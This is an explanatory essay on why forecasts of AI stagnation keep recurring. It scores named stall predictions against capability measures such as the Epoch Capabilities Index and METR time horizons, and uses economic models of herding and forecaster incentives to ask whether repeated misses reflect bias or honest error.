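# Why predictions of AI stagnation keep recurring

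## Stall forecasts and their record

In most years since 2018, some prominent scientist, investor or journalist has predicted that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) was about to stop or slow sharply, but so far it has continued. AI has improved quickly since the early 2010s, when researchers began to get strong results from deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. In the 2020s, developers improved AI mainly by scaling, which means building models with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

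Investors use predictions of AI stagnation to decide whether to pay for data centers, and governments use them to decide how urgently to write rules. Forecasters may keep predicting a stall because it brings them attention or income, because they favor a rival approach to AI, or because they remember earlier disappointments in the field. They may also have made honest, reasonable forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Choosing between these explanations requires a record of who predicted what, which is hard to compile because people use "AI has hit a wall" to make at least five different claims.

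### What makes a stall forecast

A stall forecast is a prediction that the capabilities of the best AI systems will soon stop improving, or will improve much more slowly. To check one, a reader needs to know which quantity the forecaster expects to stall, by what date, and with what confidence. A forecaster who doesn't name the quantity can later point to whichever measure stayed flat, and a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong because the stall could still come. Confidence matters for scoring a forecaster over several predictions. If the chance of a stall really is 20 percent each year, a forecaster who gives that figure will still see five years without a stall about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so five such years don't show that the forecaster was wrong.

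Few forecasts about AI, hopeful or doubtful, have all three parts, but one from 1959 comes close. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's guess that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", meaning 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. His guess was conditional on success within a century, which he thought more likely than not. The quantity is vague, but the dates are firm enough for later readers to tell that he was too early.

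The researcher Filip Piekniewski did nearly the reverse in a 2018 blog post, *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. Piekniewski compared predicting one to predicting a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to come, though nobody can say when. His forecast is highly confident but has no date, so no run of good years can count against it. Most stall forecasts fall somewhere between his and Good's. Their present tense ("is hitting a wall") implies a date of about now, but they don't state a quantity or a level of confidence.

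### Four claims that sound the same

People who predict a stall sometimes mean only that one method of improvement is giving lower returns. Developers may find, for example, that doubling the training data improves a model less than it used to. Progress at the frontier would stall only if the other methods also gave lower returns, and developers have several. One is test-time compute, also called inference-time compute, which gives a trained model more computing time to reason about a problem before it answers.

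A claim that AI is not yet profitable is different from a claim that it has stopped improving. Companies can lose money on systems that improve every month, especially if they cut prices to compete while paying for ever larger data centers. Losses can slow progress, since a company that cannot borrow cannot buy chips, but a forecaster who predicts a stall from losses has to explain why they would cause one and how long that would take.

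Progress may also be slower than an aggressive forecast without stalling, as when a group expects a capability in 2027 and it arrives in 2029.

Lastly, some people argue that developers should slow down by choice. This is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and its advocates tend to think that AI is improving too fast for anyone to keep it safe.

### Three cases from 2026

*AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) is titled like a stall forecast but is largely about finance. Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the technology industry, contends that AI needs $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself. He starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centers at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, and puts the total cost at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, although those inputs multiply to between $15.2 trillion and $19 trillion. He doubts that banks can issue enough debt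 to cover it, and he points out that Anthropic must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for the computing power it has ordered. These are dated claims about revenue and debt, and they could all be right even if models keep improving until the money runs out.

The second case is the report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which a panel of experts convened by Stanford University assesses the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve takeaways from November 2026. The first is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits of data and computing power, so the frontier is moving toward reasoning and inference-time compute. In the twelfth, the panel calls the pace of development unprecedented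 and says that the next five years should surprise people just as much if that pace holds. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to drive the next phase, and quotes its verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel claims lower returns from scaling and poor returns on investment, but it does not forecast a stall, although a reader who saw only Constantin's headline might think it does.

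Stanford's other regular survey of the field, the AI Index, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion the same year. It found that AI capability is "accelerating, not plateauing", according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Both can be right, because the AI Index finding is about what models can do, while the AI100 takeaway is about one way of improving them.

The third case is OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals to slow development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because he thought AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about that summer. On November 30 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence.

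Calls like these make other people's forecasts harder to score. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI laboratories to slow development voluntarily. If the best models improve little for a few months because their makers held them back, someone who predicted a technical limit should get no credit. Commentators already conflate forecasts of a voluntary slowdown with other claims about stagnation. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, a market commentary in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, presents the safety slowdown as potentially good for profits, since only 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went on serving paid use.

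### Measuring the frontier

Whether AI progress has stalled depends on the measure, and a single test is a poor one because no model can score above 100 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, performance rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in one year, according to AI Index figures reported by OODA Loop. Scores now have almost no room to rise, even if models keep improving. The rise is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

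Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in the field, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score of the model on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

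A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using harder tests to compare models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Epoch anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to call a model at 150 a fifth better than one at 125. Differences in score are still meaningful, because on any given benchmark, a gain of a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

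In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score, 125.8. The best score rose to 142.3 in December 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, then to 150 in August 2025 with GPT-5 and 167 in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. It rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and nearly 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. A stall would appear as a run of new models with little or no gain, and there is none at these dates.

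The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it is built from. A skeptic who thinks benchmarks miss what matters will not accept it as a way to judge stall forecasts, and one of the best-known forecasts is based on that view.

### The prominent calls

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is the longest-standing and most public critic of deep learning. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) reprints the core of his March 2022 article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In the 2022 article, he argued that the measures that improved with scale did not capture "genuine comprehension", and that scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's size and its error in predicting text, were observations that "might not hold forever".

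Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a milder stall forecast in a 2023 interview with the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*. Several reports followed in late 2024, when the news site The Information described disappointing results from Orion, OpenAI's next model. Nick Potkalitsky, a writer on AI and education, wrote more generally of a "moment of technological plateau" in Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*. The long-awaited launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted more stall forecasts.

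| Date | Speaker | Wording | Claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Marcus, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | The method is near its limits and needs others beside it | Deep learning produced GPT-4 and its successors. Open: whether human-level AI needs other methods |
| May 2018 | Piekniewski, blog post | "AI Winter Is Well on Its Way" | Funding and interest will collapse, at no stated date | Investment grew to a scale that the AI100 panel calls unprecedented. Open by construction |
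| March 2022 | Marcus, article | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | Scaling will not yield comprehension, and its laws may fail | GPT-4 came out a year later. Partly right: returns from scaling training alone fell. Open: comprehension |
| October 2023 | Gates, *Handelsblatt* interview | In German; in substance, that GPT models had reached a plateau | GPT-5 will not be much better than GPT-4; he allowed that he might be wrong | GPT-5 scored about 24 ECI points above GPT-4 |
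| November 2024 | The Information, as quoted in Persuasion | Gain "far smaller compared with the jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4" | One unreleased model improved less than its predecessor had | Partly right about larger training runs. Reasoning models took the frontier from 142.3 to 150 by August 2025 |
| November 2024 | The investor Marc Andreessen, as quoted by Marcus | Models "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" | The leading models have stopped improving | The frontier gained about 25 ECI points from December 2024 to September 2026 |
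| August 2025 | The computer scientist Cal Newport, *The New Yorker* | "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" | A question about a plateau, with no date or probability | The frontier gained 17 ECI points in 13 months |

The narrow forecasts held up best. The Information reported on a single model, and the AI100 panel reached a compatible view of scaling two years later. Potkalitsky, who knew about o1, went further and attributed its gains to "optimization rather than fundamental advances", treating the new method as more evidence for the plateau. This is a mistake in a forecast about capabilities, where what counts is how well the best systems perform, by whatever means. It is reasonable if the forecast is about a method, because a prediction that larger training runs will disappoint gains some support when developers then turn to something else.

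Marcus has made both kinds of forecast, which is why people still argue over his record. In February 2025 he granted that test-time compute would help for a while on some problems, but argued that it would probably not be enough. Developers were demonstrating it in mathematics and coding, where they can generate large amounts of training data and check the answers automatically, and he doubted that the gains would carry over to the open-ended real world. He also pointed out that the newest systems invented facts and were costly to run. His doubt about open-ended work is specific enough to test, and the evidence on it is still mixed.

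The claims that capabilities were already stalling did worse. Andreessen described a ceiling and Gates a plateau, and the best models improved soon after each claim. Gates admitted that he could be wrong and tied his doubt to a named future model. This makes his forecast the easiest in the table to check, although there is no agreed measure of "much better".

The table covers only famous predictions, so it can't be used to calculate how often skeptics in general are wrong. Journalists and opponents remember a bold prediction that failed, but nobody keeps a list of the people who privately expected a slowdown, gave it modest odds and moved on. The table does show that prominent forecasts of a stall in capabilities have failed repeatedly.

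### Misses in the other direction

Optimists have also been wrong, and for longer. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosive development in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, also in Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years.

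Some of these early forecasts look worse in retelling than they were. People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Skeptics deserve to be quoted just as carefully, since many more people see a headline such as "hitting a wall" than read the qualifications under it.

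The most closely watched optimistic forecast of recent years is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes, month by month, how AI might come to automate AI research and then far surpass people. The group later estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in a subsequent assessment about 75 percent. At those rates, a development the scenario expects in a year would take about 18 or 16 months. By these estimates, the forecast was too fast, but progress came nowhere near stalling over the period they cover. The estimates call for some caution because the group was grading its own forecast.

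Ramez Naam, an outside critic, judges the scenario more harshly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with data that OpenAI released on how its staff use AI. He measures how long a task, in human working time, a system can complete with 80 percent success. He finds that from June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly on OpenAI's real internal work than AI 2027 implied. It also fell short of projections based on benchmark tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. He attributes this to benchmark designers needing tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messier part of real work. Naam calls current capabilities impressive, and his criticism is of an aggressive forecast. His evidence covers four months and mostly one company, but it bears on Marcus's doubt about open-ended work and is a better argument for caution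 than anything in the table of calls.

Most experts expect much less progress than AI 2027 predicts, and they may be expecting too little. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts alongside people with strong records in forecasting competitions, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That conclusion also rests on benchmarks, so Naam's objection applies to it. The more benchmark scores overstate useful work, the weaker the conclusion is.

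## How failed forecasts can recur without bias

Prominent stall forecasts could fail year after year even if no forecaster was biased. Hundreds of people comment on AI, a stall is possible in any year, and readers best remember the boldest predictions. Anyone who blames money, loyalty or politics for the repeated failures has to point to something this simpler account doesn't explain.

### The arithmetic of repeated misses

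Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of stalling in any given year. The chance of eight years in a row without a stall is then 0.9^8, or about 43 percent, so someone who warned of a 10 percent risk in each of those years has given no reason to suspect bias. Eight misses are much harder to explain for someone who was 70 percent sure of a stall each year. If that confidence were justified and the eight calls were independent, the chance of all of them failing would be 0.3^8, or about 0.007 percent.

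Eight yearly forecasts of a stall by the same person are not independent, because the person usually has the same reason every year, such as a theory that scaling cannot take neural networks much further. If the theory is wrong, all eight forecasts fail together. In the extreme case, where the theory implies an immediate stall and the forecaster is 70 percent sure of it, the chance of eight misses is 30 percent, the same as the chance that the theory is wrong.

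That makes the misses less damning, but it also means the forecaster should have learned from the early ones. Suppose a stall has a 50 percent chance each year if the theory is true and no chance if it is false. A forecaster who starts out 70 percent sure that the theory is true should be 54 percent sure after one year without a stall, and less than 1 percent sure after eight. A forecaster who is still 70 percent sure by then needs a new reason to believe the theory.

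Different forecasters also make the same mistakes. Several of the predictions in late 2024 followed the same reports about one unreleased OpenAI model, so counting each as a separate miss exaggerates the failure. Older records have this problem too. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the predictions in one collection of AI forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

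The number of predictions needs no special explanation either. If 5 percent of 500 commentators sincerely expect a stall and each says so once a year, they will produce 25 predictions a year, about one a fortnight. Bold predictions are also remembered longer than careful ones. People still quote Herbert Simon's "within twenty years" from 1960, but Muehlhauser also found a much more cautious passage from that year by the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider allowed 15 years for people to make use of a close partnership with computers before machines could do much thinking alone, and added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

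Honest disagreement easily explains the number of stall forecasts, but it explains their confidence less well. Someone who puts the chance of a stall at 10 percent has no honest reason to write that AI is hitting a wall. If bias played no part, the people who wrote this must have been sincerely sure of it, and must have become less sure as the years passed.

### Why a careful person might expect a stall

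Skeptics often start by noting that exponential trends end. Marcus warned in 2022 that scaling laws might not last. In a later talk, covered in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he compared them to Moore's Law, the decades-long regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects to a projection that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030, calling it a "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the mistake of extending a newborn's early growth indefinitely. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, is more guarded. It argues that every earlier runaway process reached some limit, and that AI could be the first exception, but nobody should count on it.

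The argument that all such trends end is weak on timing, because it holds in every year of a trend, including the first. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten replied that AI has already gone from simple chatbots to web search, step-by-step reasoning and agents that carry out tasks, and that skeptics should explain why it would stop at this stage in particular.

The finite supply of money, chips and electricity is a better guide to when progress might slow. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. If every equal step in capability cost ten times as much as the one before, a developer whose first step cost $1 billion would need $100 trillion for the sixth, close to a year's output of the whole world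 economy. Developers can avoid this only by finding cheaper ways to get the same gain. They have done so repeatedly, but a skeptic can reasonably doubt that they always will.

Skeptics also argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. METR itself wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced its time horizons, that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Besides the automatic marking that Naam criticizes, METR's tasks never involve working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR (2026) also reported that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks.

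This is good evidence that AI is less capable than its scores suggest, but not yet a reason to expect a stall. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. If benchmarks always exaggerated the horizon tenfold, performance on real work would lag by a little over three doublings, or about 15 months, but would improve at the same rate. Progress on real work would be slower than on benchmarks only if the exaggeration grew over time.

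### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam claims that the gap is growing. He is unlikely to be loyal to the skeptics, because Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on the blog Noahpinion, introduced him there as normally among the most "wide-eyed of techno-optimists".

That essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Many people in the industry expect each generation of AI to build its successor faster than the last, until capabilities surge within a year or even days. Naam calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

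In a simple model, much cruder than his, feedback sustains itself if one unit of improvement leads, through better research, to at least one more unit. If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, one unit leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 more, which leads to 0.01 to 0.04 more, and so on. The total approaches 1.11 to 1.25 units. AI would then add 11 to 25 percent to each improvement people made, which is useful but far from an explosion.

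Naam argues against acceleration but does not predict a stall. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology", and he says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In November, Naam compared AI 2027 with OpenAI's and Google's data at 80 percent success. He added METR horizons that he extrapolated from models' ECI scores.

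| Extrapolated task length | Multiple of OpenAI's real-work length | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| From the original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the ECI frontier on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last extrapolation comes to 26.7 hours, so the real-work lengths are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

These gaps are huge, but their size depends heavily on the choice of an 80 percent success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of Naam's OpenAI data, estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. One can fit a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks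 as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The task length at which agents succeed half the time then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. The length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

These are rough estimates, because each curve has only two points and the 80 percent lengths are far below any task in the two groups. Still, they show how two honest people could read the same report and disagree about whether AI had improved much. Someone who can check an agent's work and retry after a failure will care about the 50 percent figure, while someone who needs to leave the agent unsupervised will care about the 80 percent figure. Marcus takes the second view when he calls 50 percent success "a low bar".

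OpenAI's data also have problems. The company warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Averages also obscure large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but in 25 percent of attempts to write code for running finished models. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier September data had needed at least one human intervention.

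Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI. A METR report on Anthropic conflicts with his view. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI is responsible for a majority, perhaps 80 percent, of the current acceleration there, though outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Naam may therefore be right about OpenAI and Google but wrong about the frontier as a whole.

OpenAI's report contains no sign of a stall. According to the iXBT article, the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year for the frontier since late 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest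 model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Forecasts without dates

Undated forecasts, like Piekniewski's of an AI winter, cannot fail. The economist Quiggin (2026) also gives no date in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, where he describes a future in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves many other fields largely unaffected. He writes that most of the money spent on data centers would then be lost, and the boom in building them would come to "a shuddering halt". He finds this a bit more plausible than AI taking over the economy, but says that "no one can tell for sure". His forecast is about investment rather than capabilities.

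Such a forecast can still be reasonable, since people often understand why something will happen without knowing when. A forecaster might be 70 percent sure that scaling will reach a limit within a 30-year period, with every year equally likely. After eight years without a stall, they should still be about 63 percent sure. The same evidence should have led the earlier forecaster, who expected a stall within a year or two, to abandon that view almost entirely.

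Dates are also hard to predict because small differences in growth rates change them a lot. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, even though he thinks superintelligence could come as early as 2027. Going from a 12-hour task to a 2,000-hour one, about a year of human work, takes a little over seven doublings. That would take 2.7 years at 135 days per doubling, or 4.2 years at 210 days, which Greenblatt gives as the historical rate.

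An undated warning may be enough for an investor deciding whether to borrow heavily, but it doesn't much help a government decide whether to pass a law this year or in five years. A forecaster who doesn't know the date can still give odds for each year, which others can score against what happens.

### Telling bias from honest error

Four kinds of evidence could distinguish bias or a response to incentives from an honest mistake: private views that differ from public ones, unwillingness to bet, different standards for the two sides, and forecasts that change with incentives. Each applies to optimists as much as to skeptics.

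The most direct evidence would be private messages in which a forecaster contradicts their public claims. Publicly arguing for less than one believes does not count as a contradiction. Another Astral Codex Ten commenter pointed out that someone who puts a danger at 90 percent may argue publicly that it is at least 10 percent, because that is easier to defend and already justifies the policy they want. Private messages also cannot reveal motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence more leniently when it supports a welcome conclusion, because people who have convinced themselves of a forecast repeat it in private.

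Betting makes a false claim costly. Someone who is 70 percent sure of a stall within a year should want to stake $100 on it at even odds, for an average gain of $40. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent should ask for at least $900 in winnings for every $100 staked. A refusal to bet is harder to interpret. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a critic told an optimist that his weak offer meant he was extremely averse to risk, didn't believe his own forecast, or had left out some conditions. The optimist answered that he was uncertain about timing and wouldn't be shocked if the explosion took about a decade.

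How people live can also indicate what they believe. One Astral Codex Ten commenter dropped out of an AI doctorate in 2016 because he thought deep learning was a fad. An anonymous recollection proves little, but if it is true, he gave up a doctorate because of a sincere mistake. A skeptic on the same site complained that people who put the chance of transformative AI at 25 percent often don't live as though the other 75 percent mattered.

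A preference for one kind of evidence is easy to confuse with a double standard. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people who see AI as a normal technology look at markets, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Either preference is defensible, but it would be a double standard to dismiss benchmarks as unrealistic when they rise but cite them when they flatten, or to trust a company's internal figures only when they are flattering. Naam mostly avoids this. He relies on OpenAI's figures, asks Anthropic to publish the same kind, and calls the forecasters he criticizes honest and often "stunningly accurate".

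Showing that payoffs drive a forecast requires a case where the payoffs changed and the evidence didn't, such as an investor who sells AI shares and starts predicting a stall the same week, with no new results to cite. Honest forecasters change their minds when the evidence changes. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by August, but that month he reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, erred in the opposite direction. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She works at METR, so a reader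 might suspect that this influenced her, but the new measurement is enough to explain why she changed her mind. She told her readers that the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

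## What skeptics and optimists gain from their forecasts

A forecast can bring its author money and attention long before anyone knows whether it is right. Its reputational payoff is the standing, audience or income the author gains or loses by making it, whether or not it comes true. Such payoffs can explain repeated stall forecasts only if people gain by predicting a stall they privately think unlikely. Economists have worked out when forecasters gain by doing this, and when they do better to repeat what everyone else says.

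### Herding and exaggeration

Forecasters tend to herd when being wrong alone is worse for them than being wrong with others. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why managers may copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. In its model, some managers are able and others are not, and employers can judge them only by their decisions and results. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, while the others see random noise, so a manager who decides differently from colleagues looks less able. If everyone makes the same investment and it fails, no single manager stands out. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) calls this sharing the blame. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that herding arises in nearly every version of the model, even if able managers do not see the same evidence.

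A bank analyst who privately doubts that AI will keep improving still has a reason to publish the usual forecast of steady progress, because if a stall follows, the whole profession will have been wrong together. This herding discourages stall forecasts for as long as most people expect progress.

When being right alone brings a large reward, forecasters do the opposite and exaggerate their differences. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modeled forecasters who all have the same information and agree on the odds of every outcome. Their pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on publicity, which goes to whoever predicts the exact outcome and is split equally if several people do. If only accuracy counts, everyone forecasts the average expected outcome. If only publicity counts, the forecasters spread out until

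n(x) = N × f(x)

where N is the number of forecasters, f(x) is the probability of outcome x, and n(x) is the number of people who predict it.

Suppose that 100 commentators all put the chance of a stall at 20 percent and care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who turn out to be right. Twenty of them will predict a stall and 80 will predict progress. Each of the 20 has a 20 percent chance of getting a twentieth of the publicity, and each of the 80 has an 80 percent chance of getting an eightieth. Both average 1 percent of the total, so nobody gains by switching. The commentators would seem to the public to disagree about AI even though they all hold the same view.

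Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, derived both effects from one set of assumptions. An honest forecaster averages what everyone already expects (m) with what they alone have learned (s), giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

honest forecast = (τs + νm) / (τ + ν)

Here τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν is the precision of the common expectation. Suppose most people expect the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise 14 points next year, but one forecaster has equally precise evidence that points to 6. The honest forecast is 10. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, a forecaster who wants to look well informed does best to forecast 12, as if the private evidence had pointed to 10. If the forecaster were in a contest where only the most accurate entrant wins, they would forecast below 10, where there are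 fewer rivals.

Studies of economic forecasters give more support to exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work showing that forecasts are positively correlated with their errors, so high forecasts tend to be too high, as they would be in a contest. Laster and colleagues sorted 20 years of American growth forecasts by the forecaster's employer. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies, which presumably want accuracy most, stayed closest to it. The consensus was more accurate than almost all the individual forecasters.

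Selection could also explain this pattern, since someone with unusual views may be more likely to leave a bank and work alone. An established reputation also makes dissent safer. Laster and colleagues cite a study by the economist Owen Lamont in which forecasters with longer careers were more willing to depart from the consensus. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which a good reputation has this effect because it strengthens confidence in private evidence and reduces the penalty for a bad outcome.

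### When an unlikely forecast pays

Suppose a commentator privately puts the chance of a stall at 20 percent. A correct stall forecast would be worth 10 units of reputation because few people made it, and a wrong one would cost 1. A correct consensus forecast, that progress will continue, would be worth 1, and a wrong one would cost nothing because nearly everyone made the same mistake. On average, the two forecasts are worth

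stall: 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

consensus: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The commentator therefore gains more by predicting the outcome they think unlikely. This advantage shrinks as the penalty for a wrong stall forecast, c, grows. Predicting a stall is worth 2 − 0.8c. At c = 1.5, both forecasts are worth 0.8, and above that the consensus forecast is worth more.

With the same rewards, a commentator who thinks a stall has probability p gains by predicting one if p is greater than (1 + c)/(11 + c).

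| Cost of a wrong stall forecast | Probability above which predicting a stall pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |

Only at a cost of 9 would commentators predict a stall exactly when they thought it more likely than not.

These numbers are invented, but in practice a forecaster often loses almost nothing by being wrong. On the radio show Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt said that people who make a wild prediction that comes true keep reminding everyone of it, while nobody has much reason to list the ones that failed. His example was his mother, who predicted a stock-market crash every year and was right twice in 15 years. With the payoffs above, she would have gained 20 for her two hits and lost 13 for her misses, for a total of 7. Predicting no crash every year would have gained her 13. She does better by predicting crashes only if people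 forget her misses, which leaves her with the full 20.

A correct stall forecast also earns more credit when fewer people make it. If sharing the credit with other forecasters cut the reward from 10 to 5, the forecast would be worth only 0.2, well below the value of the consensus forecast. The rewards can therefore support some stall forecasters, but not an unlimited number. The same arithmetic applies to an optimist who privately gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving next year but announces that it will. Levitt said that the incentives favor "either cataclysmic or utopian predictions".

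### How audiences reward boldness

If audiences think critics are clever, skeptics have a further reason to be negative. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes two experiments on this by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in 1983. She edited book reviews from *The New York Times* to be either positive or negative and asked participants to rate the reviewers. Participants rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and competent. The year before, Amabile and a colleague had found that people judged others' work more harshly when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience.

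A published replication of the 1983 result is hard to find, and people may judge someone who criticizes a novel differently from someone who predicts where a technology will go. Even if AI skeptics are also rewarded for sounding negative, that doesn't show that they seek the reward. Progress Focused also describes a study by Justin Berg in which circus managers were no better than laypeople at predicting which new acts audiences would like, and underrated the most novel ones. Performers predicted the success of other performers' acts better than managers did, but overrated their own. Both groups could have made these mistakes sincerely, and AI critics and developers might make them too.

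A correct bold forecast also impresses people more than it should. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while those who overreact to one piece of evidence predict them often and are occasionally right.

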